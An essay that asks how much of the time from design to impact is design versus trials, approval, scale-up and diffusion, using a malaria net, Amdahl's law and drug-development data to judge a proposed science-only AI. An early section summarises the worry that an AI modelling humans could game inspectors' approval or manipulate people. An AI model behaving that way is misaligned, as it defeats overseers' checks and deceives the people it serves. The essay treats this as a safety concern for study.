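# How much of the time from design to impact is design, and how much is testing, approval, scale-up and diffusion

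## The stages from design to use, and how to time them

Time-to-impact is the calendar time between the start of work on a design and its use on a scale that changes outcomes, such as deaths from a disease or the price of electricity. For a medicine, a power plant or an aircraft, it is usually years and often decades. Design takes only part of that time, and the rest goes to trials, permits, building factories and the slow spread of the finished product. The length of the delay affects the return on research spending. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) cites a British calculation in which the health gains from cardiovascular research return 13% a year if they arrive after ten years, 9% after 17 and 6% after 25.

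How the time divides up also matters for AI safety, because some people who work on it propose building AI that does only science and engineering. Such a system might help to cure diseases without learning enough about people to deceive them. It could deliver much of what people hope to get from a general AI if most of the time between an idea and its effects goes on research and calculation, but much less if most of it goes on clinical follow-up, construction and persuading people.

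### Where the idea of a science-only AI comes from

The case for the restriction goes back to *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), an essay by Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at the AI company DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They use "human model" to mean anything in an AI system that represents what people want, approve of or do. Their main example is an advanced AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Engineers first run it on invented city data, and the designs look good. If the system models transit but not people, the designs probably are good. If it also models human approval, it may have found designs that suit the inspectors better than the passengers, and the inspection is no longer an independent check. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam from past papers instead of the material. They add that a system with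 an accurate model of people would need only a small change to start manipulating them, so an ordinary programming error could do more harm.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, developed this idea into a proposal called "STEM AI". Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools (methods for inspecting a model's internal workings) to check that it considers nothing beyond those problems. A plainer name is science-only AI, meaning an AI restricted to science and engineering, without models of people or of itself. Current large language models do not qualify, because they learned from text written by people and very often about people. "Scientist AI", a similar-sounding proposal in *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, does not qualify either. It would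 have no goals of its own, but its developers would train it to explain human behaviour, and LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes training it to distinguish what is true from what somebody has merely said.

Both texts concede that usefulness is a weak point. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that even if a system solved theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing, it is unclear how that would lead to a better future. Hubinger calls the narrow range of uses perhaps one of the biggest sticking points, but argues that solving purely technical problems such as protein folding or nanotechnology could yield larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI. Neither text estimates how much of the path from a solved problem to those gains is technical.

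### Five stages, and a bed net that went through them

The path from design to impact has five stages. Design means finding and specifying what to make, including the research and calculation needed. Testing covers the physical or clinical trials that show whether the design works and is safe. Approval means getting permission from a regulator, permitting body or grid operator, including the wait for it. Scale-up means building plants and supply chains and raising output to commercial volume. Diffusion is the spread of the product among its users.

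The development of one mosquito net illustrates all five stages. Since the 1990s malaria control has relied on nets treated with pyrethroids, a class of insecticide to which mosquitoes in many countries have become resistant. The German chemical company BASF made a net, Interceptor G2, that combines a pyrethroid with chlorfenapyr, an insecticide that kills mosquitoes in a different way. Farmers and urban pest controllers had used chlorfenapyr since 1995, according to *Chlorfenapyr metabolism by mosquito P450s associated with pyrethroid resistance*. The design problem was the coating, which had to keep the chemicals on the net through repeated washes but still let them reach a mosquito that landed on it, according to *Malaria innovation* (Humphreys and Eaton, 2023). BASF had already worked on this for several years when it began collaborating in 2011 with the Innovative Vector Control Consortium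 (IVCC), a non-profit body that develops such products.

Testing came next, partly to check the net's durability. BASF claimed that the net would protect for at least three years or 20 washes (Shine, *BASF unveils new mosquito net in battle against malaria*). *A Chlorfenapyr Mixture Net Interceptor® G2 Shows High Efficacy and Wash Durability* reports on how the net withstood washing and how well it worked against resistant mosquitoes in West Africa. In July 2017, BASF announced that the World Health Organization (WHO) had recommended the net (BASF, 2017). The net has been available to health ministries since 2018, according to the company's *Beating insecticide resistance*.

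Approval came in two parts, with more testing in between. Researchers ran two large randomised trials, covering 39,000 households in Tanzania and 54,000 in Benin, and found that the new nets nearly halved malaria incidence compared with pyrethroid-only nets. Pilot schemes in five countries ran alongside the trials from 2019 to 2023. The Tanzanian results appeared in March 2022, in *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness against malaria*. The two-year results from Benin followed in January 2023, according to IVCC's *Evidence base to support a WHO policy recommendation for Interceptor® G2 grows* (2023). WHO issued a strong policy recommendation for nets of this type in areas with pyrethroid resistance on 14 March 2023, according to the Keeping the Promise report. An IVCC director told Humphreys and Eaton that every government wanted the nets only after this recommendation.

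Buyers wanted dual-insecticide nets, but the higher price was an obstacle. In early 2023, a dual-insecticide net cost about $2.70, compared with $1.98 for a pyrethroid-only net. The Gates Foundation and MedAccess, a social finance company, had already narrowed the gap by guaranteeing BASF a sales volume in return for a lower price. Two health funds covered the remaining difference for the duration of their project, and buyers procured 37 million dual-insecticide nets in that time.

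Diffusion is harder to measure. According to Beat Malaria's *Join The Safety Net*, improved nets rose from 10% of the nets manufacturers shipped in 2019 to 84% in 2024. That rise was fast, but it covers more than one kind of net, so it doesn't show how quickly any one kind spread. Of the 181 million treated nets that countries distributed in 2024, 75 million contained piperonyl butoxide, a different way to counter insecticide resistance, according to CIDRAP's *WHO celebrates progress against malaria, but warns that hurdles remain*.

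### Starting and stopping the clock

How long the net took to develop depends on which start and end dates are used. Counting from 2011, it took six years to reach the first WHO recommendation, in 2017, and twelve to reach the second, in 2023. Counting from 1995, when chlorfenapyr was first used against pests, it took 28 years to reach the second. The six-year figure is itself uncertain, because BASF describes more than a decade of collaboration with IVCC and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, which is hard to reconcile with a count from 2011 to 2017.

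Any study of time-to-impact must choose a starting point. Basic discovery, first design and first prototype are all defensible, and they can be decades apart. In *How long does biomedical research take?*, Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015) traced seven health interventions in Britain, and they admit that their starting points are to some extent arbitrary and have a major effect on the totals. They started the count when someone defined a clear intervention and selected it for testing, which for a drug is when it is first synthesised for that purpose. The count therefore excludes the research that made the drug conceivable, along with a good deal of thinking.

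The choice of end point matters as much as the choice of starting point. Approval is the easiest date to find and first sale is nearly as easy, but wide use is what matters most to people. Hanney and colleagues stopped at the start of a national roll-out. For amlodipine, a heart drug, that gave 23 years, of which 17 came after the first late-stage trial had begun. Stopping at marketing approval would leave out much of those 17 years and so make design's share of the total look larger. The end point makes an even bigger difference in their smoking case, where it took 26 years from the first evidence that smoking harms health to reach a ban on television advertising, and 54 to reach a widespread advertising ban.

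People often quote a figure of 17 years from research to medical practice without regard to these choices. Morris and colleagues reviewed 23 papers on delays in health research and found few that measured the same thing. Three sources arrived at 17 years. One added up separate studies of successive steps, one followed citations back through four generations of papers on the care of newborns, and one gave 17 years as the upper limit from drug discovery to sale. Morris and colleagues suspect that citation indexes and human memory do not reach back much further. A later article, *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, gives the figure more support. It cites a group of studies that measured from the start of research to some form of adoption and clustered around 17 years. But an average of this kind doesn't show how much of the 17 years each stage took.

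Several of the studies in the review traced treatments in use back to the research behind them, which finds only successes. A failed project has no date of first use, so it isn't counted in the average. Whether this distorts the timing depends on how the attempts were arranged. Suppose a firm tries one design at a time, a failed attempt takes two years, a successful one takes eight, and one attempt in five succeeds. On average, four failures will come before the first success, so the wait is 16 years, although the successful project took only eight. If better design raised the success rate to one in two, the average wait would fall to ten years, even though a successful project would still take eight. A firm that ran its attempts at the same time would still spend money on the failures but would lose much less time.

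### Overlap and the critical path

Adding up the lengths of the stages gives the right total only if each stage begins when the previous one ends, which rarely happens. The finishing date depends on the critical path, the chain of dependent steps with no slack. Suppose a company is developing a new product. Testing starts in year 2, as soon as there is a prototype, while designers are still working on the details. The company starts work on its factory in year 3, when the design is final. It can start selling the product only once it has both the factory and the approval.

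| Stage | Begins (year) | Ends (year) | Length (years) | Years on the critical path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Testing | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Approval | 6 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale-up | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Diffusion | 7 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | | 14 | 10 |

The stages add up to 14 years, but the product is in wide use after ten because some of them overlap. Design takes three years, but an instant design would save only two, because the third year already overlaps with testing. Building the factory in half the time would save nothing, because it would stand idle until approval. Halving the testing time would bring approval forward two years, to year 5, but would save only one year overall, because the factory would not be ready until year 6. Shortening one stage can therefore change the critical path, which complicates the use of Amdahl's law, the standard formula for the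 gain from speeding up one part of a process.

Hanney and colleagues allowed for overlap between stages by timing each one from its own start to the start of the next. A British study of screening for aneurysms, dangerous swellings of the main artery, ran from 1984 to 1991, but the first randomised trial began in 1989, so they counted the study as five years instead of seven.

The same reasoning applies to the bed net. The IVCC director whom Humphreys and Eaton interviewed argues that dropping one of the two large trials would save a lot of money and also time. He is surely right about the money, but the time saved looks modest because the trials overlapped. If WHO had acted just as promptly on the Tanzanian results alone, its recommendation might have come about ten months sooner, even though each trial followed its households for two years.

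### What fills a stage

Readers cannot tell from a stage's name what people were doing during it, or whether they were doing anything. Morris and colleagues separate the effort a task requires from waits that add nothing. A finer division into five categories is more useful for the question about AI: thinking, physical or biological processes, building, waiting for decisions, and persuading or coordinating people.

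All of these occur in the net's development. Working out how to bind an insecticide to a fibre is largely thinking, and a science-only AI should be good at it. Wear over three years and malaria infections over two are physical and biological processes that an AI can't speed up, though it might make some of the observation unnecessary. Humphreys and Eaton report considerable interest in predicting the effect on malaria from studies of mosquitoes and from mathematical models, which would reduce the need for long trials. But these predictions would save time only if WHO decided to accept them in place of trials.

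Building means manufacturing tens of millions of nets and the plant to make them. Waiting for decisions covers the months in which a committee has the finished file; a clearer file may help, but it doesn't change when the committee meets. Persuasion and coordination include the volume guarantee, an agreement among parties who each needed to know what the others would accept. They also include getting a family to sleep under a net every night of the year, when people often prefer to sleep outside on hot nights. Here the restriction on a science-only AI also affects design. *Thoughts on Human Models* concedes this about the transit system, noting that it is hard even to state the task of designing something for people without some model of them.

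Some of the delay is also useful, but a count of years doesn't distinguish it from delay caused by, say, a lost form. Trials identify products that don't work or that cause harm. A funder's representative told Humphreys and Eaton that a slower roll-out of the new nets may not be a bad thing, because the massive use of pyrethroids caused resistance to them.

Several kinds of evidence show how the time divides between stages. Companies, regulators and grid operators keep records with firm dates for drugs, power plants and aircraft, but the records seldom explain what happened between those dates. Researchers can ask developers about this in surveys, though the results depend on memory and on which firms choose to answer. Histories of technologies go back to the invention but tend to cover the ones that succeeded. Maturity scales such as technology readiness levels provide common milestones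 across industries, and software has unusually full data on release and use. Cases in which authorities deliberately shortened testing or approval are the closest thing to an experiment, and comparisons of simulations with physical tests show how much testing a computer might replace. Studies of AI used in the later stages measure its effect directly, but only for systems that model people, so the only evidence for an AI that doesn't is expert estimates and calculation.

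## What theory says about speeding up one stage

A faster designer shortens the design stage and leaves the other stages as long as they were. Amdahl's law, which programmers use to work out how much a program gains when they speed up only part of it, gives the effect on the whole project. Suppose a project takes time T, and a new tool speeds up a share p of it by a factor s. That share used to take pT and now takes pT/s. The remaining (1 − p)T stays the same, so the new total is T × ((1 − p) + p/s). Dividing the old total by the new one gives the speed-up of the whole project:

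S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If design takes two years of a ten-year project, p is 0.2. A designer who works ten times as fast finishes in about ten weeks, and the project takes 8.2 years, a speed-up of 1.22. An infinitely fast designer would cut the project to eight years, a speed-up of 1.25, so almost all of the possible gain comes from the first factor of ten. The upper limit on the speed-up is 1/(1 − p), which depends only on the share of time that the tool affects.

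| Share of time affected (p) | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

A project can finish ten times faster only if the steps that aren't sped up take no more than a tenth of the original time on its critical path.

### Ways past the limit

The law holds only if the other stages keep their length and order, and both can change. Suppose the ten years consist of two years of design, four of testing and four of building a factory. A company that builds the factory during the tests will finish in six years, a speed-up of 1.67, even though no stage gets shorter. Design now takes up a third of the total instead of a fifth, so speeding it up would shorten the total by a larger proportion. But the company risks building a factory for a product that fails its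 tests. An AI could reduce that risk by producing designs that are more likely to pass, but someone would still have to fund the factory before the tests are finished.

Better designs can also shorten testing directly. Suppose that three of the original project's eight years after design are spent correcting a fault and repeating a trial. A design without that fault would save those three years. Even if the design work still takes two years, the project would take seven years instead of ten, a speed-up of 1.43, which is more than infinitely fast design achieves on its own.

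How much this is worth depends on predictive validity, or how well a model or early test forecasts the result in real use. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) used the concept to explain why the cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold after inflation between 1950 and 2010, although the tools had improved enormously. In the 1980s and 1990s alone, the number of drug-like molecules that one chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. Scannell and Bosley measured predictive validity as the correlation between candidates' scores on an early test and their results on a later, more definitive one, such as a trial in patients. In their model, when good candidates are rare, a change of 0.1 in this correlation can offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of candidates a firm can screen for the same money.

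A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose that test scores and true quality both follow a bell curve, and that a firm develops whichever candidate scores highest. If it screens 1,000 candidates with a test whose correlation with true quality is 0.3, the winner will on average be 0.97 standard deviations better than a typical candidate. Screening 100,000 candidates raises that to 1.32. Screening only 1,000 but raising the correlation to 0.4 gives 1.30, almost as much. A larger search finds higher scores, but when the test is poor, a very high score is mostly luck.

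Scannell and Bosley suspect that average predictive validity has fallen over the decades, because good disease models lead to good treatments, which leave researchers working on the diseases with poor models. This hypothesis fits the history, but many people in drug discovery would regard a difference of 0.1 in predictive validity as too small to notice or impossible to know. AI that proposes molecules faster adds to the number of candidates, while AI that predicts what a molecule will do in a patient could raise predictive validity. That improvement would also be hard to detect, and it may take years of trials to confirm.

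When a firm makes one attempt at a time, every failure adds to the wait for a success. If each attempt takes six years from design to the end of testing, the average wait is 60 years at a 10% success rate and 20 years at 30%, so better prediction appears to save 40 years.

But an industry seldom waits for one attempt to fail before it starts the next. If ten independent attempts begin together, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65% when each has a 10% chance and 97% when each has a 30% chance. Running batches of ten until something works takes 9.2 years on average in the first case and 6.2 in the second. The higher success rate now saves three years instead of 40, because running the attempts in parallel has already removed most of the wait. No success rate can bring the average below the six years that a single attempt takes. Better prediction would still save money by letting the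 industry run fewer attempts. It would save a lot of time only where each attempt has to learn from the last, or where all ten rest on the same mistaken theory and fail together.

### Weak links

Economists apply similar reasoning to whole fields of research and to whole economies. In a weak-link model, every task is necessary and plenty of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another, so the slowest or scarcest input limits output. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, illustrates this with different kinds of average. If two equally important inputs both start at 1 and one grows without limit, their ordinary average also grows without limit, but their harmonic mean, which gives more weight to small values, never rises above 2. Amdahl's law gives overall speed as a weighted harmonic mean of the speeds of the parts.

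Jones divides research into many tasks, some done by people and some by machines. He assumes that about a third of research spending goes on things other than labour, in line with American and OECD figures. If that third became infinitely productive, and tasks combined as in a harmonic mean, research would go 2.25 times as fast. If AI made up only half of that third, and the microscopes, buildings and materials in the other half did not improve, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

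These limits are higher than Amdahl's law would give because Jones assumes the laboratory can reallocate its budget. With p at one third, Amdahl's limit is 1.5. Once the machines need no funding, the laboratory can spend their third of the budget on the remaining tasks, which then receive 1.5 times as much as before. This raises the limit to 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. Extra money can speed up tasks that benefit from more staff or equipment, but it can't shorten a two-year follow-up of patients, so Amdahl's lower figure is the safer guide to calendar time.

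In Jones's model, how many tasks an AI can do matters more than how well it does them. An infinitely capable AI that took over a quarter of the research tasks people now do would make research at most four times as fast. Taking over 90% of them would raise the limit to 225 times, and a tenfold speedup would require taking over about half. These figures all assume that tasks combine as a harmonic mean. Jones has some evidence for this from an earlier study of teams in hundreds of scientific and technical fields, in which he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated that the typical field comes close to a harmonic mean. But that study compared teams made up of different people, so applying its result to AI and laboratory work is an extrapolation.

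Jones also appeals to experience. His computer takes a minute to do a calculation for a large regression, a standard statistical method, that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. Another economist, Charles Jones (2026), says in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that this is because people still have to decide what to calculate and which hypothesis to test.

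Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that 87% of the growth in American business productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had kept improving but had never taken on new tasks. In their simulations, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive, but not until around 2060. The draft is preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti identified the tasks machines had taken over by asking ChatGPT, a measurement they call heroic. The figures deserve less confidence than the mechanism, in which growth becomes explosive only when machines take over the last of the weak links.

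### Three positions on AI and the pace of change

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, accepts that bottlenecks exist but thinks many will be overcome. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* starts from the point that an air force with too few planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He proposes asking in the same way how much extra intelligence helps when something else is scarce, and calls this the marginal returns to intelligence.

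Amodei lists five limiting factors. The outside world has its own speed, which limits how fast experiments on cells and animals can run. Data may be lacking, as in particle physics, where theorists have too few measurements to choose between their theories. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Human constraints include laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. The last factor is the laws of physics. Amodei expects these factors to limit what intelligence can do at first, but he expects that intelligence will later make it possible to get around many of them, for instance through a laboratory method that replaces an animal experiment.

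He estimates that biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years with what he calls powerful AI, meaning millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He thinks that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that more and better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. This is fair evidence that a shortage of ideas delayed those discoveries. But a list of famous discoveries that could have come sooner leaves out those that everybody had thought of but could not make until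 the right instrument existed.

Amodei's estimate is of how much a field produces in a year, not how long one project takes. A field that runs ten times as many projects side by side will eventually produce ten times as many results a year, even if each project takes as long as before. But running more projects doesn't speed up results that depend on one another. If a cure requires five discoveries in sequence, and each takes two years of experiments, it will take ten years however many researchers there are. Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, because experiments take time and some have to follow others. He also expects drugs that work very well to get through trials in about a year.

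*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes the broader claim that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the amount of thinking that AI systems do grows hundreds of times faster. Once AI matches human researchers, total effort will grow at something like AI's pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for ideas becoming harder to find and for researchers duplicating each other's work when they work at the same time, so that 100 times the effort in a year brings only about 30 times the progress. They calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to rise about 600-fold over the ten years, and in their conservative scenario it rises ten-million-fold.

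They agree that experiments, equipment and human drug trials will slow things down, and allow for this by assuming that the required increase is ten times larger. But in a weak-link model, no amount of extra thinking is enough once experiments are the scarce input. A footnote in their paper shows how much the result depends on such assumptions. If research tasks become harder to do in parallel as the number of AI researchers grows, a ten-million-fold increase in effort produces productivity growth of 19.6% a year, not far above the 15% that would count as a tenfold acceleration. They concede that the case then no longer seems clear, especially if ideas also become harder to find.

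The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much slower change. They compare AI to electricity, but deny that this understates its impact (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). *AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of AI methods from the making of products and from their adoption, and holds that each has its own timescale. Narayanan's slides of the same title give an example from software, in which a language model is the invention, an AI code editor is a product, and people who build simple apps with it are early adopters. In areas where mistakes are dangerous, they argue, institutional, organisational and regulatory speed limits keep adoption decades behind what the technology can do. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits are, and should be,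 outside the AI. In terms of Amdahl's law, self-improvement would increase the speedup of the affected stage (s) without changing the share of the original time that stage takes up (p).

Their speed limits apply most directly to AI as a product. A hospital may take decades to let an AI choose treatments, but a drug that an AI designed reaches patients through the same channels as any other drug. Amodei observes that medicines, once developed, generally do get used. The limits therefore apply to AI-designed products only as far as those products face their own delays, which differ between a drug, a reactor and a computer program.

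### The assumption on which they part

Some of the disagreement is about what to count. MacAskill and Moorhouse count ideas and inventions, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor count effects on society. Both pairs would be right if a century's worth of inventions arrived in a decade but took several more decades to get factories, permits and buyers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between what AI can do, its deployment and the transformation of society. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while their median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires deployment, was 2116.

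They differ mainly in how far they assume intelligence can replace the slow inputs rather than merely complement them. If a good enough simulation can stand in for an experiment, then p grows as AI improves, and the limit from Amdahl's law rises with it. If it can't, a more intelligent AI only finishes its thinking sooner and waits longer for the next result. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, say that in AI research too, an input can become a bottleneck to the extent that the other inputs complement it. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between the two camps largely to the weight that economists give to weak links.

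MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the slowest fields do not hold back overall progress, because it is an average across fields, and advances in mathematics or computer science could make up for a standstill in medicine. Benjamin Jones thinks this is the wrong kind of average, because people need many different things and the economy therefore gains least from further progress in the areas that have already advanced most. He also argues that bottlenecks within each field add to those between fields. At least for a patient waiting for a particular drug, progress in mathematics does not make up for a standstill in medicine.

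Both sides cite AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins and whose creators won a Nobel Prize. Amodei sees it as proof that AI can solve biological problems that people had worked on for decades without success. Jones says that this enormous gain on one task has done little to speed up drug design as a whole. Both can be right, because a drug also needs a target, a safe dose and evidence from patients.

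A science-only AI would have fewer ways around the bottlenecks than the AI Amodei describes. His system gives people instructions, orders materials and directs experiments, and he expects it to help reform clinical trials. A science-only AI, with no model of people, could still suggest a better experiment or replace one with a calculation, but it could not persuade a regulator or manage a building site. For this kind of AI, the disputed assumption is only that calculation can replace physical tests.

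### The missing shares

Amdahl's law gives the limit on overall speedup for a given p, but the value of p cannot be derived from theory. The limit is 1.25 if design takes a fifth of the time and 5 if it takes four fifths, so the result depends mainly on the share chosen. Jones calls for researchers to measure, field by field, which tasks AI can do, how well it does them and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. He points to PaperBench, which splits the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. When he was writing in 2025, the best AI system could do 21% of them, but that result covers only one kind of computer-based research at one point in time.

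Spending is much easier to measure than time, but it is a poor substitute. A company may spend very little during months of waiting for a permit or for patient follow-up to end, while a large design team can use up a large budget in weeks. The one-third share in Jones's examples is a share of money, so it can't serve as p.

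## Drug development: what programme records show

Regulators publish documents on each drug they approve, so outsiders can date its clinical development fairly precisely. The years before the first human trial are harder to date, because a company can start work on a drug without telling anyone. Most of the design happens in those early years, so the best records cover the stage that faster design would affect least.

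### From target to approval

*Drug Development* (Sertkaya and Berger, 2024), a cost study for the US government, describes the usual route to approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator. Researchers first look for a target, something in the body whose activity a drug could change to treat a disease. They screen many compounds for a "hit", one that interacts with the target. Chemists then modify the hits so that the body absorbs and keeps enough of the drug, and the drug has few effects beyond the intended one. A science-only AI would be most useful here, although people would still have to make and test the compounds. Researchers then test the drug on animals and cells to find out whether it is likely to be safe, and at what dose. These studies belong to testing, but most records group them with design.

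Before testing a drug in people, a company sends the FDA its animal results, manufacturing information and trial plan, and the FDA has 30 days to object. Phase 1 tests safety and dosing in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 tests the drug in several hundred patients and provides the first evidence of whether it works. Phase 3 enrols 300 to 3,000 patients or more to check both safety and benefit thoroughly, and companies run two or three such trials for a typical application. The FDA then reviews the results and inspects the factory, so at least some of the scale-up has to happen during the trials.

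### Adding up the steps

The phases overlap, because a company can start phase 2 as soon as it has the first safety results from phase 1. Sertkaya and Berger account for this using ratios from an earlier study by DiMasi and colleagues (2016), in which phase 1 lasted 33.1 months but phase 2 began 19.8 months after phase 1 did, about 60% of the way through. They apply the same ratio to their own 27.8-month phase 1 and get 16.6 months from the start of phase 1 to the start of phase 2.

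| Step | Full length (months) | Months until the next step begins |
|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | 31.2 | 31.2 |
| Phase 1 | 27.8 | 16.6 |
| Phase 2 | 34.0 | 27.2 |
| Phase 3 | 38.0 | 25.9 |
| FDA review | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Total | 147.2 | 117.1 |

Measuring each stage from its start to the start of the next, a drug takes 117 months, or nearly ten years, to develop, and 27% of that time comes before human trials. If AI reduced the time before trials to zero, the whole process would be 1.36 times as fast.

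The first row is the weakest. Sertkaya and Berger say the 31.2 months begin when chemists synthesise the compound, but they also include finding the target and the first hits, which normally come before anyone synthesises the final compound. They use the same 31.2 months for all 13 disease areas, so the figures can't show whether some kinds of drug take longer to design than others. The totals range from 98 months for eye drugs to 133 for pain and anaesthesia, but all of that variation comes from the trials and the review.

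*How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul et al., 2010) allows roughly 5.5 years for the work before human trials. Using that figure in the first row raises the total to 152 months, the share before human trials to 43%, and the limit on the speed-up to 1.77. The longer figure is probably better for judging an AI that would also choose targets and find hits. Both figures overstate the share that is strictly design, because they include animal tests, and they leave out the years of basic biology that led researchers to suspect the target.

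### How long the clinical years last

The other rows are easier to check. Brown, Wobst and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical development times for innovative drugs*, used FDA documents to measure the time from the start of human trials to approval for 405 of the 440 new drugs approved between 2010 and 2020. The median was 8.3 years and hardly changed over the decade. Individual drugs took from under 5 years to over 20. Sertkaya and Berger's figures for trials and review add up to 7.2 years, so their total looks a little short.

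IQVIA, which runs trials for drug makers and sells data about them, puts the median time from the start of phase 1 to approval higher, at ten years in 2025, according to a notice for a webinar on its annual report. But *Accelerating Drug Development*, a separate IQVIA analysis by Smith, Hart and colleagues, found a median of about eight years for drugs first approved between 2020 and 2024. The difference may be largely due to what they count. Smith and colleagues measure to a drug's first approval anywhere in the world and leave out Covid-19 products. The annual report treats each combination of a drug and a disease as a separate programme, so a drug tested against three diseases can count three times.

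The share of time before human trials depends on which figures go together:

| Time before human trials | With 7.2 clinical years (Sertkaya and Berger) | With 8.3 (Brown and colleagues) | With 10 (IQVIA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.2 months | 27% | 24% | 21% |
| 5.5 years | 43% | 40% | 35% |

The uncertainty about the early work matters more than the uncertainty about the trials, even though the trials take much longer. A presentation by the American think tank ITIF (2024) provides a rough check on the totals. It gives 11 to 16 years from the first patent filing or first human subject to launch, which fits the 5.5-year row better, but the starting point is too vague for a firm conclusion.

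### Recruiting, following up and waiting

A trial phase includes the time the company takes to recruit patients and then follow them long enough for the drug to work or do harm. There is often a gap between trials when nobody is testing the drug on people.

Median enrolment time in clinical trials rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 in 2025, according to the IQVIA executive Brian O'Dwyer in *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article in the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials. In *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), the IQVIA Institute attributes the increase largely to cancer trials, which made up more of the total even though they enrolled faster than before.

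*Global Trends in R&D 2025* (Roland, 2025) reports that the gaps between trials added up to 17 months per programme in 2024, down from 32 in 2022. The IQVIA Institute found that the gaps grew by three months in 2025. O'Dwyer blames late decisions about which drugs to pursue, badly timed resources and teams that were not ready for the next trial.

These figures allow a rough split of IQVIA's ten years. Recruiting for three consecutive trials, at 16.3 months each, would take 49 months. The gaps would take about 20 months, and the review would take 16, using Sertkaya and Berger's figure. That leaves 35 of the 120 months for setting up the trials, treating and following the last patients, and analysing the results. The split is only approximate because medians from different sources don't strictly add up and an early trial recruits far fewer people than a late one. IQVIA also revises its figures.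 For programmes that ended in 2024, Roland gave 9.3 years and O'Dwyer gives 8.9.

This rough sketch suggests that waiting for biological effects takes up less of the clinical period than the word "trial" implies. Much of the rest depends on how quickly doctors find patients, patients agree to take part and managers make decisions. A science-only AI could analyse results and draft the next protocol quickly, which might shorten the gaps between trials. It could do little to shorten recruitment at a busy hospital unless it reduced the number of patients the trial needed.

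### Whether a better drug gets a shorter trial

Amodei thinks it could, which is why he describes one-year trials in *Machines of Loving Grace*. In a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that the approval process developed around "drugs that barely work and often have serious side effects". He expects AI to produce many drugs whose safety and benefit are obvious, and worries that the approval process will become backlogged.

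Ruxandra Teslo, a co-founder of the Clinical Trial Abundance project, disagrees. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that the argument runs together two variables. One is the success rate, meaning the chance that a drug entering trials proves safe and effective, which is now about 10%. The other is the speed of the trial, which depends on recruitment, regulation and how fast the disease progresses. Better design raises the success rate, but a company that is certain its drug works must still recruit the patients and wait for their results. (She credits the one-year figure to Amodei's interview. In that exchange his host, Dwarkesh Patel, supposes a year, and Amodei says only that trials will go much faster, "but not infinitely fast". The essay does contain the figure, so her reply still addresses his view.)

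Teslo's best evidence comes from osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, mainly in women after the menopause. Researchers can imitate it in rats by removing the ovaries, and the rats' response to a drug predicts the human response unusually well. Teslo reports that 83.7% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% for all diseases. Yet these trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Fractures are uncommon even among people at high risk, and a trial has to run until there have been enough to show a difference between the groups.

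So a high success rate does not by itself make a trial short. But the rat model only predicts that a drug will work, without making it work better. Amodei's claim is about drugs with large effects, and effect size does change how long a trial needs to be.

A standard formula shows by how much. Suppose a trial gives half its patients the drug and half a placebo, and let h be the rate of fractures on the drug divided by the rate on placebo. For a 90% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% level of significance, the trial needs about

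42 / (ln h)²

fractures in total. A drug that prevents 30% of fractures (h = 0.7) needs about 330. A drug that prevents half of them (h = 0.5) needs only 88.

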